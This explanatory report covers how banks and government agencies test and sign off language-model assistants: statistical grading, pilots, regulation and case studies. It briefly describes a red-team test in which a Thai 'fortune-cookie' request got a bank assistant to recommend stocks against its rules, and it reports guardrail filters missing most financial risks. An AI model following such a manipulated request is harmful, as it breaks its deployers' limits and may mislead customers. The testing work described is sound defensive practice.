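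Specialists are slow to grade the drafts, so many testers use another language model instead. This lets them test thousands of drafts, but the model adds its own errors. Suppose the bank has a model grade 1,000 drafts, and it flags 50 (5%) as bad. Specialists have already checked the grader on a separate sample and found that it catches 80% of bad drafts and correctly passes 97% of good ones.

The flagged drafts are a mixture of bad replies that the grader caught and good replies that it flagged by mistake. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the relationship, which for the bank's test is:

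flagged rate = (share of bad replies caught × true rate) + (share of good replies wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

Solving for the true rate gives the correction that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends:

true rate = (flagged rate + share of good replies passed − 1) ÷ (share of bad replies caught + share of good replies passed − 1)

For the bank, the estimated share of bad replies is (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.97 − 1), or about 2.6%. The 1,000 drafts therefore contain about 26 bad replies, of which the grader caught 21 and missed 5. It also wrongly flagged 29 good ones. At this rate the bank would send about 5,200 bad replies a year, which is far above its limit for serious errors but about half as many as the raw 5% suggests.

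The correction is sensitive to small errors in the grader's measured accuracy. If the grader actually passes 95% of good replies instead of 97%, the true failure rate is zero, and if it passes 99%, the rate is 5.1%. A check on 100 good replies can't reliably distinguish these possibilities. Even if the bank knew the grader's accuracy exactly, a sample of 1,000 drafts would leave a range of roughly 0.8% to 4.4% for the true failure rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance of the corrected figure grows with the inverse square of the denominator in the formula, so weaker graders increase the uncertainty. With a grader that catches 60% of bad replies and passes 90% of good ones, the margin of error from sampling the drafts would be about 50% wider.

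*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to account for this uncertainty in the result. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from reviewers of scientific papers were similar. On 164 calibration pairs, it correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers used these accuracy figures to correct its results on a much larger set, then recalculated the answer 10,000 times with slightly different figures to see how much it changed. They acknowledge that the method assumes GPT-5.4 is equally accurate throughout the larger set.

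A bank that checks its automated grader only on complaints about fees could be badly wrong about the grader's accuracy on complaints about fraud. Indira Saravanan and Fraser compared three automated safety judges that flagged similar shares of answers overall, between 14% and 20%. But on questions about fraud and scams, Google's ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% of the answers and the Allen Institute's WildGuard flagged 16.2%.

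A grader may make the same mistakes as the assistant if both use the same model or come from the same developer. If the assistant misreads a refund rule, the grader may misread it too and approve the answer. Leigh Bates of PwC, the accounting and consulting firm, warns of this risk in AI Verify Foundation's report but adds that PwC has not seen it in its own assessments. To check for it, the bank needs to test the grader on errors the assistant has actually made, because errors that staff invent may be easier to spot. If the grader catches 80% of invented errors but only 50% of the assistant's own, the true failure rate in the example is 4.3%, not 2.6%.

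Specialists should read all 300 drafts in the final test. An automated grader that wrongly flags 3% of good drafts would flag about nine of the 300 even if all were perfect, so it can't show on its own that the assistant made no errors. During development, when the bank wants to compare many versions quickly, it can use the grader and have specialists read every flagged draft and a random sample of the rest.

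### Fixing faults and testing again

When a draft fails, the bank needs to find where the fault began. The AI Verify Foundation describes how SoftServe, a software firm, did this at Changi General Hospital in Singapore, where an application summarises medical reports and recommends follow-up care. SoftServe compared the facts the model extracted with those a specialist had recorded. It then ran the extracted facts through the decision tree in the medical guidelines and compared the result with the application's recommendation. Ordinary software could make both comparisons, so the hospital relied less on a model to grade the output.

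The bank can run similar checks on the complaint assistant, testing whether it extracted the right dates and amounts, found the right policy, and applied that policy correctly in the letter. These checks are worth making on successful drafts too, because an assistant that retrieved the wrong policy may have produced the right refund by luck.

After a repair, the bank should rerun the failed cases and then test the assistant on complaints that its engineers have never seen. Suppose the assistant fails on 12 of the first 300 complaints, the engineers add an instruction for each, and the assistant then passes all 300. If the new instructions fit only those 12 complaints, the assistant may still fail on 4% of new ones, which would be 8,000 bad replies a year. At that rate, it would almost certainly fail at least once in a test on 300 new complaints.

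The bank therefore needs several sets of complaints from the start. Engineers can use one as often as they like, while someone outside the project keeps the others sealed and releases one for each formal test. Once engineers have seen the failures in a sealed set, they can use it only for practice. A bank with 200,000 complaints a year can easily replace that set, but a small agency may have to limit its formal tests.

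### When to end a live pilot

After the assistant passes, the bank may try it on some real complaints before a full launch. A live pilot can reveal problems that tests on stored letters miss, such as staff who approve drafts without reading them. But it also exposes customers to errors. If the pilot covers a tenth of complaints for three months, it will produce 5,000 replies, and a 1% failure rate would mean 50 bad ones.

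Many pilots have no rule for when to stop. Suppose the assistant's true rate of serious errors is 1%, which is too high for the bank. The team reviews replies in batches of 300 and plans to declare success after the first batch with no serious errors. Each batch has a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of the first ten passes is 40%. A pilot with no stopping rule may also continue for a year because no one has to make a decision, and by then staff depend on an assistant that nobody has approved.

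A better plan is to fix the number of replies and the end date in advance. For example, the bank could run the pilot for 2,000 replies, have specialists read each one before it goes out, and stop at once after any critical failure. At the end, the bank would count all the replies and then launch the assistant, repair it or withdraw it.

### What Singapore learned from testing real applications

AI Verify Foundation and IMDA launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025 to find out how organisations could test applications like this one. They matched 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations that had built or deployed applications. The participants, which included a hospital, an airport, Standard Chartered and the Singaporean bank UOB, came from Singapore and eight other jurisdictions. The rules required an outside party to test the whole application, not just the model inside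 it.

Most organisations worried about inaccurate or incomplete answers. Testers seldom used public benchmarks to check for these, because no benchmark covers a company's internal documents. They built test cases for each application and often added simulated edge cases or attacks. Almost all used language models to grade the answers, usually with human experts checking a sample.

Standard Chartered's application was the closest to the complaint assistant. It drafts emails to wealthy clients from their investment data and the bank's market views, and a relationship manager reviews each draft. According to AI Verify Foundation's *StanChart X PwC Solutions* (2025), the bank began with 20 invented customers and two drafts for each, then worked with PwC to create more, including unusual ones. PwC turned the application's instructions into a checklist and had a language model mark the drafts against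 it. Human experts marked some of the same drafts to check the model's marking.

This kind of checklist can show whether the application follows its instructions, but it won't test for any rule the instructions omit. PwC also measured consistency by comparing the wording of several drafts for the same customer. Similar wording is a weak sign of quality, since the drafts could all contain the same wrong figure.

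The bank's staff spent about 100 hours on the test and PwC's spent about 520, while using the language models cost a few hundred dollars. Most projects in the pilot were smaller. AI Verify Foundation reports that many took 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks and that most testers ran a few hundred cases. A few hundred cases with no failures can rule out a failure rate above about 1%, but not a rate of 0.1%.

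The most common difficulty was finding suitable test data, which affected 13 of the 17 applications. For example, experts had to relabel hospital records, and confidentiality rules prevented some testers from accessing the data or even the application. Testers also struggled to get enough of experts' time and to see the steps the application took between question and answer. At Standard Chartered, contracts and internal risk reviews took a long time before testing could begin. A bank that leaves three weeks for testing at the end of a project may spend all three on these preparations.

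The organisers did not ask to see the test results, and Standard Chartered's findings are confidential. The pilot is therefore good evidence of what testing involves and how much work it takes, but not of how often testing finds serious faults or whether it prevents a bad launch. Sixteen of the 17 applications were already in use, some with a limited group of users, so few of the tests could have delayed a first release.

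A permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, followed in July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports that the total had reached 30 applications by May 2026, including 13 new ones. Singapore also announced an accreditation programme for testing firms that month.

In a separate trial that began in August 2025, the Singapore government and Google studied how AI agents use computers (CSA's *AI Agents* describes the launch). In one experiment, the agents ran safety tests on chatbots before deployment. *AI Agents Sandbox*, a summary by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, says this greatly reduced manual work but the agents made errors.

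AI Verify Foundation's *Jingjai*, one of the sandbox's new cases, covers an assistant that answers staff questions about insurance and benefits at the technology arm of Thailand's KASIKORNBANK. Vulcan, a security firm, combined 11 threats, 29 attack techniques and four forms of language to make 1,276 test cases, and repeated identical attacks to catch failures that occur only sometimes. The assistant was supposed to give facts without advice, but it named specific stocks when a tester asked in Thai for a fortune-cookie message that included the best stocks to buy. It also gave answers biased against people from rural Thailand.

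Attacks in Thai succeeded slightly more often than attacks in English, though the sample was small. Attacks in Thai written with Roman letters succeeded less often, and Vulcan found that this was because the assistant didn't properly understand them. A bank that tests in several languages should therefore also ask ordinary questions in each one and check that the answers are correct, since an assistant that doesn't understand its customers may otherwise appear safe.

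## Testing and sign-off at a bank

At a large bank, a complaint assistant that has passed its tests still needs approval from outside the team that built it before it can launch. Validators, also from outside the team, first check whether the assistant performs as expected and suits its intended use. A senior manager or committee then approves, restricts or rejects it. American banks developed this routine for formulas that predict loan defaults or price bonds. Since April 2026, the official guidance behind it has not covered language models.

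### The US position

SR 11-7 was the main American guidance on model risk for 15 years. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it in 2011, after a financial crisis in which banks had relied on models that badly underestimated how far markets could fall together. On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

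In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative AI (including language models) and agentic AI from the guidance because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". They say a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for any tool the guidance does not cover. A bank can't use the exclusion to skip testing, but it has to decide for itself how much testing is enough.

Language models might have fallen outside the guidance even without the footnote. The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that turns data into quantitative estimates, and much of what a language model writes, such as a letter to a customer, is not a quantitative estimate.

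SR 26-2 is not binding, even for the models it covers. The agencies say they will not criticise a bank for departing from it, though they may still act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, withdrew the handbook booklet on model risk and announced a plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including language models and agents.

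The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November, when *Super Intelligence* (2026) introduced a framework to help examiners evaluate banks' use of AI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's current term for AI. The OCC says the framework applies more to generative and agentic AI than to older models. It divides sixteen components among six pillars, with two components appearing twice. The questions in the last column below are examples for the complaint assistant.

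| Pillar | Components | What an examiner might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | May it draft replies about fraud, or only about fees? |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality | What happens to a customer who gets the wrong reply? |
| Control | Human controls, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity | Who must approve a letter before it goes out? |
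| Oversight | Governance, human controls, performance monitoring, reporting | Which executive answers for it? |
| Resilience | Operational resilience, cybersecurity | Can staff handle the complaints if the model is withdrawn tomorrow? |
| Assurance | Testing, documentation, vendor risk, internal audit and independent challenge | Who outside the project tested it, and what did they find? |

The OCC's framework creates no new expectations for banks, and the agency does not expect them to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Banks will probably assess themselves against it anyway. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a client summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says the framework gives banks insight into what examiners may consider.

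Morrison Foerster reports that the appropriate range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how material the use is. Some principles from model risk management "may be instructive", but a bank may adapt them for models that change often, give varying answers or belong to a supplier. The OCC places vendor risk, testing and independent challenge in the same pillar, which invites examiners to consider the seller's documents and the bank's own tests together. But the framework is not prescriptive, so an examiner can't cite it to require a minimum number of test cases or a maximum failure rate.

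State agencies also supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners to use when inspecting AI (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). Four federal agencies have asked for comments on proposed guidance for managing outside firms (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026). A bank that buys a language model this winter can therefore see some of the examiners' questions in advance, but it has to prepare before most of the standards are settled.

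### Purpose and risk tier

Many banks still start from the old validation steps. In *The Mythos moment and what it means for banking*, published a month after the exclusion, the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, called many of the core principles a good starting point for generative AI. Each step needs some adjustment when someone else owns the model.

Validators begin with a statement of what the model is for. This is easy for a model that can only estimate the risk of borrowers defaulting, but a language model can do hundreds of jobs. *Model risk in the age of generative AI* (Xiao, 2026) described banks racing to understand the risks of these multi-purpose tools. The practical solution is for the bank to approve each use separately and assign it a risk tier, which determines how thoroughly validators examine it.

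The OCC suggests classifying uses by how serious the consequences of failure would be, how much agency the bank gives the system and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less, so a simple rules-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. Under this approach, the complaint assistant would move up a tier if the bank let it send letters without approval, and probably another if it could issue refunds.

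The criteria in SR 26-2 would work less well here. The agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and judge a model's importance by its purpose and its exposure, such as the size of the portfolio it affects. If the assistant wrongly denied 2,000 customers a refund of £50 each, the £100,000 total would barely affect a large bank's accounts, but some of those customers would miss a bill payment. Morrison Foerster lists customer impact and reversibility among the factors in the OCC's framework, and a bank should score both separately from its own losses.

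Staff may also start pasting fraud complaints into the assistant they use for letters about fees, though nobody has validated it for fraud cases. A written list of permitted uses helps, but blocking fraud cases in the software helps more. The bank also has to review its applications together. If ten low-tier assistants run on one developer's model, a bad update could damage all ten at once, and reviewing each assistant separately would miss that risk. SR 26-2 tells banks to consider this kind of shared dependence for traditional models, and the advice is just as sound for language models.

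### Conceptual soundness when the model is closed

For a traditional model, a validator reads the formula and checks whether it makes sense. The validator might ask why income counts for so much, or whether the developers left out a recession. A bought language model has billions of internal values that nobody can read that way, and the bank doesn't know exactly what the developer trained it on. Asking the model to explain itself is a poor substitute, because it can justify a refund convincingly with reasons that had nothing to do with how it reached the amount.

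SR 26-2 acknowledges that vendors may withhold code, data or methods, and that benchmarking a model against others is sometimes more practical than examining the theory behind it. The agencies still expect a bank to understand a vendor model's design, development data and performance. For a language model, the developer's model card and answers to the bank's questions provide some of this information, but seldom enough to explain why a particular reply was wrong.

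Validators can examine the parts the bank built. They can ask whether the assistant searches the right policy documents, whether its instructions contradict those documents, and whether ordinary software should calculate the refund so that the model only writes the letter. Moving the calculation out of the model is often the best result of a conceptual review, because a validator can read and test the code that does it.

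A second model from a different developer provides another check. Suppose the bank runs 10,000 old complaints through both models and compares the refunds they propose. Each model is wrong on 300 complaints, including 100 where both make the same mistake. By reading only the 400 cases where the models disagree, specialists would find 200 of the first model's 300 errors. They would miss the 100 shared errors, which may be the most worrying because they probably come from an ambiguous policy or a common misconception in the training data. Specialists should therefore also read a random sample of the cases where the models agree.

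Validators can also change one fact at a time. For example, they might submit 500 complaints twice, changing only the customer's name the second time. If the refunds change, the bank has evidence of possible discrimination without seeing inside the model. Replies can vary between identical runs, so the bank also has to submit some complaints twice unchanged and subtract that variation.

### Outcomes analysis without clear outcomes

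Outcomes analysis compares a model's output with what later happened. A bank that predicted a 2% default rate can wait a year and count the defaults, but no later event proves that a complaint letter written by a language model was right.

Specialists' grades are the main replacement, with the sample sizes and grader corrections that such a test needs. Banks can also count complaints that customers reopen and decisions that an ombudsman overturns. This evidence is valuable because it comes from outside the bank, but it arrives months late and depends on customers knowing that they were wronged. Complaints may therefore fall because the bank's letters are correct, or because customers are persuaded by letters that are wrong.

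It seems cheaper for a bank to run every draft through an automated filter and count the warnings, but the filters tested in *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (2025) failed to detect most of the content risks it listed for financial firms. Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues at Bloomberg drew up the list, collected examples through red teaming, and ran open guardrail models on them. These models are classifiers that flag unsafe questions or answers, and the ones tested included Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma.

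Developers built these filters mainly to catch violence, hate, sexual content and crime in general. The Bloomberg list includes disclosure of confidential information, financial misconduct and loss of impartiality, all of which can appear in a polite and well-written answer. If a customer asks which fund to buy and the assistant recommends one, the reply doesn't look toxic, but the bank may have given regulated advice that it was not allowed to give.

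The study shows that a validator shouldn't accept "guardrails enabled" as a control without testing the filter on the harms relevant to the bank. If the complaint assistant gave improper advice in 1% of its 200,000 yearly replies and the filter caught a fifth of those cases, the bank would still send 1,600 improper replies, while its dashboard showed only 400 problems. The study covers a sample of open filters from 2025 and risks as a financial data company saw them, so it doesn't show how a newer commercial filter would perform at a retail bank. Some filters let customers define their own categories, which is worth trying, but the bank should then run the same test.

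### Effective challenge

SR 26-2 defines effective challenge as critical analysis by objective experts who can get things changed. Those experts need the right knowledge, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to make others act. All of this is harder to arrange when the bank has bought the language model.

The people at a bank who understand language models best often work on the project under review, while the bank's validators may have spent their careers on credit statistics. The bank can train its validators, borrow engineers from another division or hire outside testers, whom SR 26-2 allows to validate vendor products. The agencies now say that the quality of validation depends more on its rigour than on who the validators report to. This gives a small bank useful freedom, but it also makes it easier for a project team to review its own work and describe the review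 as rigorous.

Validators also have limited authority, because nobody at the bank can order the developer to retrain its model. They can still demand new instructions, a narrower use, a human check or another supplier, and they can recommend against launch. How often proposals change after review helps show whether the challenge works. A committee that has approved 40 AI proposals in a year without changing any has either received unusually good proposals or not challenged them.

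The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* warns about structures of this kind. Enron had a risk committee, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had quality controls, but neither prevented the fraud. The article suggests asking a bank to name, without making a phone call, the person accountable for each AI agent in its critical processes. This is a good test of accountability, though the person named can still be badly informed.

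Internal audit should not fill the gap by doing the validation. Under SR 26-2, auditors generally check whether the validators' work is rigorous and do not duplicate it. Auditors who validate the assistant can't credibly audit that validation later. The temptation to use them this way may be growing. *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry* (Xiao, 2026) reported risk managers' warnings that the US was replacing supervisors with auditors, which could compromise the auditors' independence.

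### Approval with conditions

Validation seldom ends in simple approval or rejection. Under SR 26-2, a bank normally validates a model before first using it, but a bank with an urgent need may use the model sooner if it limits the use, monitors the model more closely and explains the model's limitations to the people involved. The same controls suit a language model even after validation, because much uncertainty remains.

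Approval should cover a named model version, set of instructions, document collection and use, and it should expire. The number of letters it covers can come directly from the test results:

letters allowed before the next review = serious errors the bank will tolerate ÷ highest plausible error rate

If the complaint assistant writes 300 test drafts with no serious errors, its serious error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%. If the head of complaints will tolerate at most 50 seriously wrong letters before the next review, the first approval should cover 5,000 letters. At 200,000 complaints a year, the assistant would write that many in about nine days. If specialists then reread a random 1,200 of those letters and find no serious errors, the bank has 1,500 clean cases, including the original test. The highest plausible error rate falls to 0.2%, and the next approval can cover 25,000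 letters. This only works if the assistant hasn't changed since the original test and the new complaints resemble the old ones.

Few banks are likely to follow the formula strictly, since a manager who has paid for the system wants it to handle all the complaints. But to do the calculation, someone has to write down how many customers the bank is prepared to harm before it checks the system again. A bank that launches at full volume on the same evidence accepts up to 2,000 bad letters a year without anyone saying so.

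Human review is the most common condition. The OCC's framework separates "human-in-the-loop" control, in which a person approves each output before use, from "human-on-the-loop" control, in which a person monitors the system and can step in. At about 800 complaints per working day and three minutes per letter, approving every letter takes 40 hours a day, or five full-time staff. If the bank assigns only two, they will skim. The bank should pay for all five, lower the volume or acknowledge that the control is only monitoring. Morrison Foerster notes that a person on the loop must be able to intervene in practice, and someone watching hundreds of letters go out may not be able to.

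Once the assistant is in use, the bank has to monitor for changes it could not have foreseen during validation, such as new products, new kinds of customer or a model update from the developer. The OCC's framework covers average performance as well as rare events that could do serious harm.

### Three launches

Banks publish little about their own validation, but three launches have left a useful public record.

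Morgan Stanley built an assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4 to answer financial advisers' questions from the bank's own research and procedures. According to OpenAI's account, advisers and prompt engineers graded the assistant's summaries for accuracy and coherence, and the team revised its instructions in response. The team also improved retrieval, so the assistant went from answering 7,000 questions to answering almost any question about a collection of 100,000 documents. The bank reruns sample questions every day to catch new weaknesses. OpenAI says more than 98% of adviser teams use the assistant. Expert grading and regular retesting are sensible, but this account comes from the supplier, and high use is stronger evidence that advisers find the assistant convenient than that its answers are right.

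Klarna, a Swedish bank best known for instalment payments, launched a customer-service assistant with OpenAI in early 2024. Klarna said that the assistant held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats. It also said that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, that repeat enquiries fell by 25%, and that customers resolved their problems in under two minutes, down from 11. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg News that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. The early figures may all have been accurate, but they covered speed and average satisfaction in the first month, and a validator would have asked separately about difficult cases.

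In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that call volumes were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In August the bank reversed the cuts and admitted that its assessment had not adequately considered all the relevant business factors. The workforce and its union changed the decision by challenging it. They could see the queue of calls, so the bank's validators would have done well to interview them before the launch.

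None of these accounts includes a rate of wrong answers. Standard Chartered's test in Singapore was the most thoroughly documented, but the bank kept its findings confidential. A bank planning its own launch can copy Morgan Stanley's methods, but it can't find out from the public record what failure rate another bank considered acceptable.

### The UK, Canada and Singapore

Other regulators define a model more broadly. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, has applied its supervisory statement SS1/23 since May 2024 to banks that are allowed to use their own models to calculate capital. Its definition of a model includes qualitative output, which covers a drafted letter. The PRA also expects a bank to satisfy itself that vendors' models have been validated to the bank's own standards. A bank will struggle to show this for a closed language model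 from a system card, so the PRA's separate expectation that the bank validate its own use of the product matters more.

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published its final Guideline E-23 in September 2025. The guideline includes AI methods in its definition of a model, covers models from vendors, and bases the depth of review on a risk rating. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) consulted on AI risk management guidelines between November 2025 and January 2026. It proposed that financial institutions keep an inventory of their AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the institution relies on it.

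| Country | Document | Language models | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | SR 26-2 | Excluded; the OCC has a separate framework for examiners | April 2026; OCC framework November 2026 |
| United Kingdom | PRA SS1/23 | Inside the general definition of a model | In effect since May 2024 |
| Canada | OSFI E-23 | Covered as AI methods | Takes effect on 1 May 2027 |
| Singapore | MAS guidelines, as proposed | Named explicitly, along with agents | Twelve-month transition after the final version |

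The exclusion matters most to banks that operate only in the United States. An international bank that uses the same complaint assistant in London and New York has to validate it for the PRA anyway, so dropping the work in New York would save little.

### Relief from a bad rule, or a gap

The argument for the exclusion is that SR 11-7 fits language models poorly. Regulators wrote it for statistical models with readable formulas and measurable outcomes. A validator who applied it literally to a language model would demand documents that no developer provides and back-tests that make no sense, and the bank might abandon a useful tool or produce a lot of irrelevant documentation. American Banker's otherwise critical article describes removing that friction as sound regulatory thinking, and reports that the American Bankers Association welcomed the room for innovation. *Bank examiners already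 have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) argues that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely.

Critics accept much of this but object to removing the framework without a replacement. The American Banker article distinguishes that from removing a framework because it does not fit, and predicts that examiners will keep asking how a bank tests and challenges its AI. It also notes that the Government Accountability Office found SR 11-7 to be legally a rule, although the regulators had called it guidance. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) similarly argues that banks still have a duty to face the risks. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general go further and want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies.

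The prediction about examiners has proved correct. By June, regulators were asking about AI in routine examinations (PYMNTS, *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI*, 2026). In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that three US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about advanced models. They asked about Chinese technology, agents in cyber defence and whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems. These questions are reasonable, but they would not reveal whether a bank's complaint assistant misstates refund rules.

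Bank examiners can ask for better testing of a language model more easily than they can require it. *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that in August the two agencies finalised standards directing examiners towards material financial risks. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* describes a shift away from concerns about process and documentation, which include weak testing of a language model until customers lose money. The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has asked the regulators to scrap the new limits because they could obstruct oversight of AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

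The exclusion was probably right, since the old guidance fit badly. The weakness is that banks choose their own standard, examiners have questions but no criteria for a passing answer, and the threshold for criticising a bank has risen. Together, these conditions mean that a careless bank may hear nothing from its supervisor until the ombudsman's decisions start to arrive, though they will make little difference to a careful bank, which would have tested the assistant properly anyway. The agencies could reduce this risk without writing a rigid rule by publishing worked examples of adequate validation for a few common uses, such as drafting letters or searching policies.

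Examples would not help with the closed model itself, which every bank now investigates separately and with little success. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026), a document from several bank trade groups, raises the Bank Service Company Act as a way to hold vendors accountable. The act lets federal regulators examine certain companies that perform services for banks. If it applied to a model developer, one examination could cover questions that hundreds of banks are asking. But examination findings are confidential supervisory information, as the trade groups point out, so regulators would have to find a way to tell banks what they had learned.

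## Testing and sign-off at a government agency

US bank regulators have left language models out of their guidance on model risk, but the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and management, has written rules for how agencies use them. The main document is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21. In it, OMB tells agencies to adopt AI faster but also sets minimum safeguards for uses that affect people's rights or safety. Many of these safeguards carry over from a 2024 memorandum that M-25-21 replaced in April 2025. Inspectors were still holding agencies to them in September 2026.

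### Which uses count as high-impact

The safeguards apply to "high-impact" uses, in which the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on matters such as civil rights, health, or access to housing, credit, jobs and government services. OMB also lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, deciding who gets benefits, looking for benefit fraud and hiring federal staff. An official who thinks a listed use doesn't meet the definition has to explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can overrule the official at any time.

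Suppose an agency wants a language model to summarise disability claims for the caseworkers who decide them. A caseworker signs every decision, but OMB says that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. Whether this use is high-impact depends on how much the decision relies on the summary. A caseworker who reads the whole file and uses the summary as an index still makes the decision herself. If she reads only the summary, it largely determines her decision. The agency may not know which its staff are doing.

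An assistant that only answers the public's questions may fall outside the definition of high-impact AI because it makes no decisions. But if it wrongly tells someone that they don't qualify, they may never apply, and then there is no decision to review. Agencies can still classify such services as high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) did so for a call-centre voice bot, according to Government Executive (2026).

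### Testing, assessment and signature

Before launching a high-impact use, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment. The agency must also train the staff who operate the system, arrange suitable human oversight, monitor the system after launch, let users give feedback, and offer human review and appeals where appropriate.

The tests must reflect the results the agency expects in the real world. If the agency can't examine a bought model directly, OMB suggests that it query the service and observe the answers, or give test data to the seller and obtain the results. The first method is better because, with the second, the seller tests its own model and could train the next version on the test data. OMB separately recommends checking that sellers have not done this, and an agency can make it harder for them by sending new cases each time.

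OMB sets no sample size or maximum error rate, so an agency could arguably comply by testing 50 easy claims. The agency would learn much more if it tested a random sample of real files and had caseworkers agree beforehand on what counts as a bad summary, as in the bank's test of its complaint assistant.

The impact assessment has seven parts. The questions in the table are examples for the disability summaries.

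| Part of the assessment | What the agency might ask |
|---|---|
| Purpose and expected benefit | Do caseworkers decide faster than they do now, and at least as accurately? |
| Data and model capability | Can the model read handwritten medical notes? |
| Effects on privacy and civil rights | Does it leave out more evidence for people with mental illness? |
| Reassessment | What will the agency retest if the seller replaces the model? |
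| Costs | Does the time saved pay for the licence and the checking? |
| Independent review | What worries a colleague who did not help develop it? |
| Risk acceptance | Which official will sign? |

The independent reviewer has a similar role to a bank's validator. The official who accepts the risk must receive the reviewer's comments, but OMB doesn't give the reviewer power to stop the launch. OMB also encourages agencies to choose an official who answers for the programme's results. Such a person understands the service well but usually wants it to launch. The official's acceptance of the risk is separate from any security approval, so a seller's FedRAMP authorisation can't replace it.

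Pilots are exempt from the safeguards if they are limited in scale and length and the chief AI officer certifies them. People must be able to opt out where possible. OMB sets no maximum scale or length, so a pilot that keeps growing could avoid the full assessment for a long time.

The chief AI officer can also waive individual safeguards but can't delegate that power. The officer must explain in writing why the safeguard would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary, and review the waiver every year. According to National Law Review, the National Archives plans to grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances".

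### What goes into the contract

A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers purchasing. Contracts must prevent sellers from using non-public government data to train commercial models without the agency's explicit consent, and must protect the agency from being locked in to one seller. For high-impact uses, contracts must also let the agency carry out the safeguards in M-25-21. OMB also recommends that agencies document a product's known limits and the origin of its training data, and keep testing it in real conditions after purchase.

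In December 2025, another OMB memorandum, M-26-04, added a requirement that contracts for language models cover truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, then wrote AI-specific terms to take effect on 19 October 2026. According to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026), these terms include some changes that industry groups had requested.

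An agency still has to write its own standard for the job. If it is buying a model to summarize disability claims, for example, the contract could give it four weeks to test the final version before launch, and let it refuse payment if more than 1% of summaries omit evidence that would change the decision. Without such a clause, the agency could find a serious fault and still owe the full price.

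### What agencies have reported

Agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. For 2025, 41 agencies listed about 3,600 uses, nearly 70% more than the year before, and classified 445 of them as high-impact. The VA alone reported 215 of those. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts what the agencies said about safeguards for the 445:

| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not applicable | Not stated |
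|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment testing | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 0 | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | 0 | 318 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

These figures may make the situation look worse than it is. An agency may have done the work but left the entry blank, and many of the uses have not launched. The count may also miss later updates. In April 2026, for example, the VA filled in the missing entries for its 90 high-impact uses then in operation. However, Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

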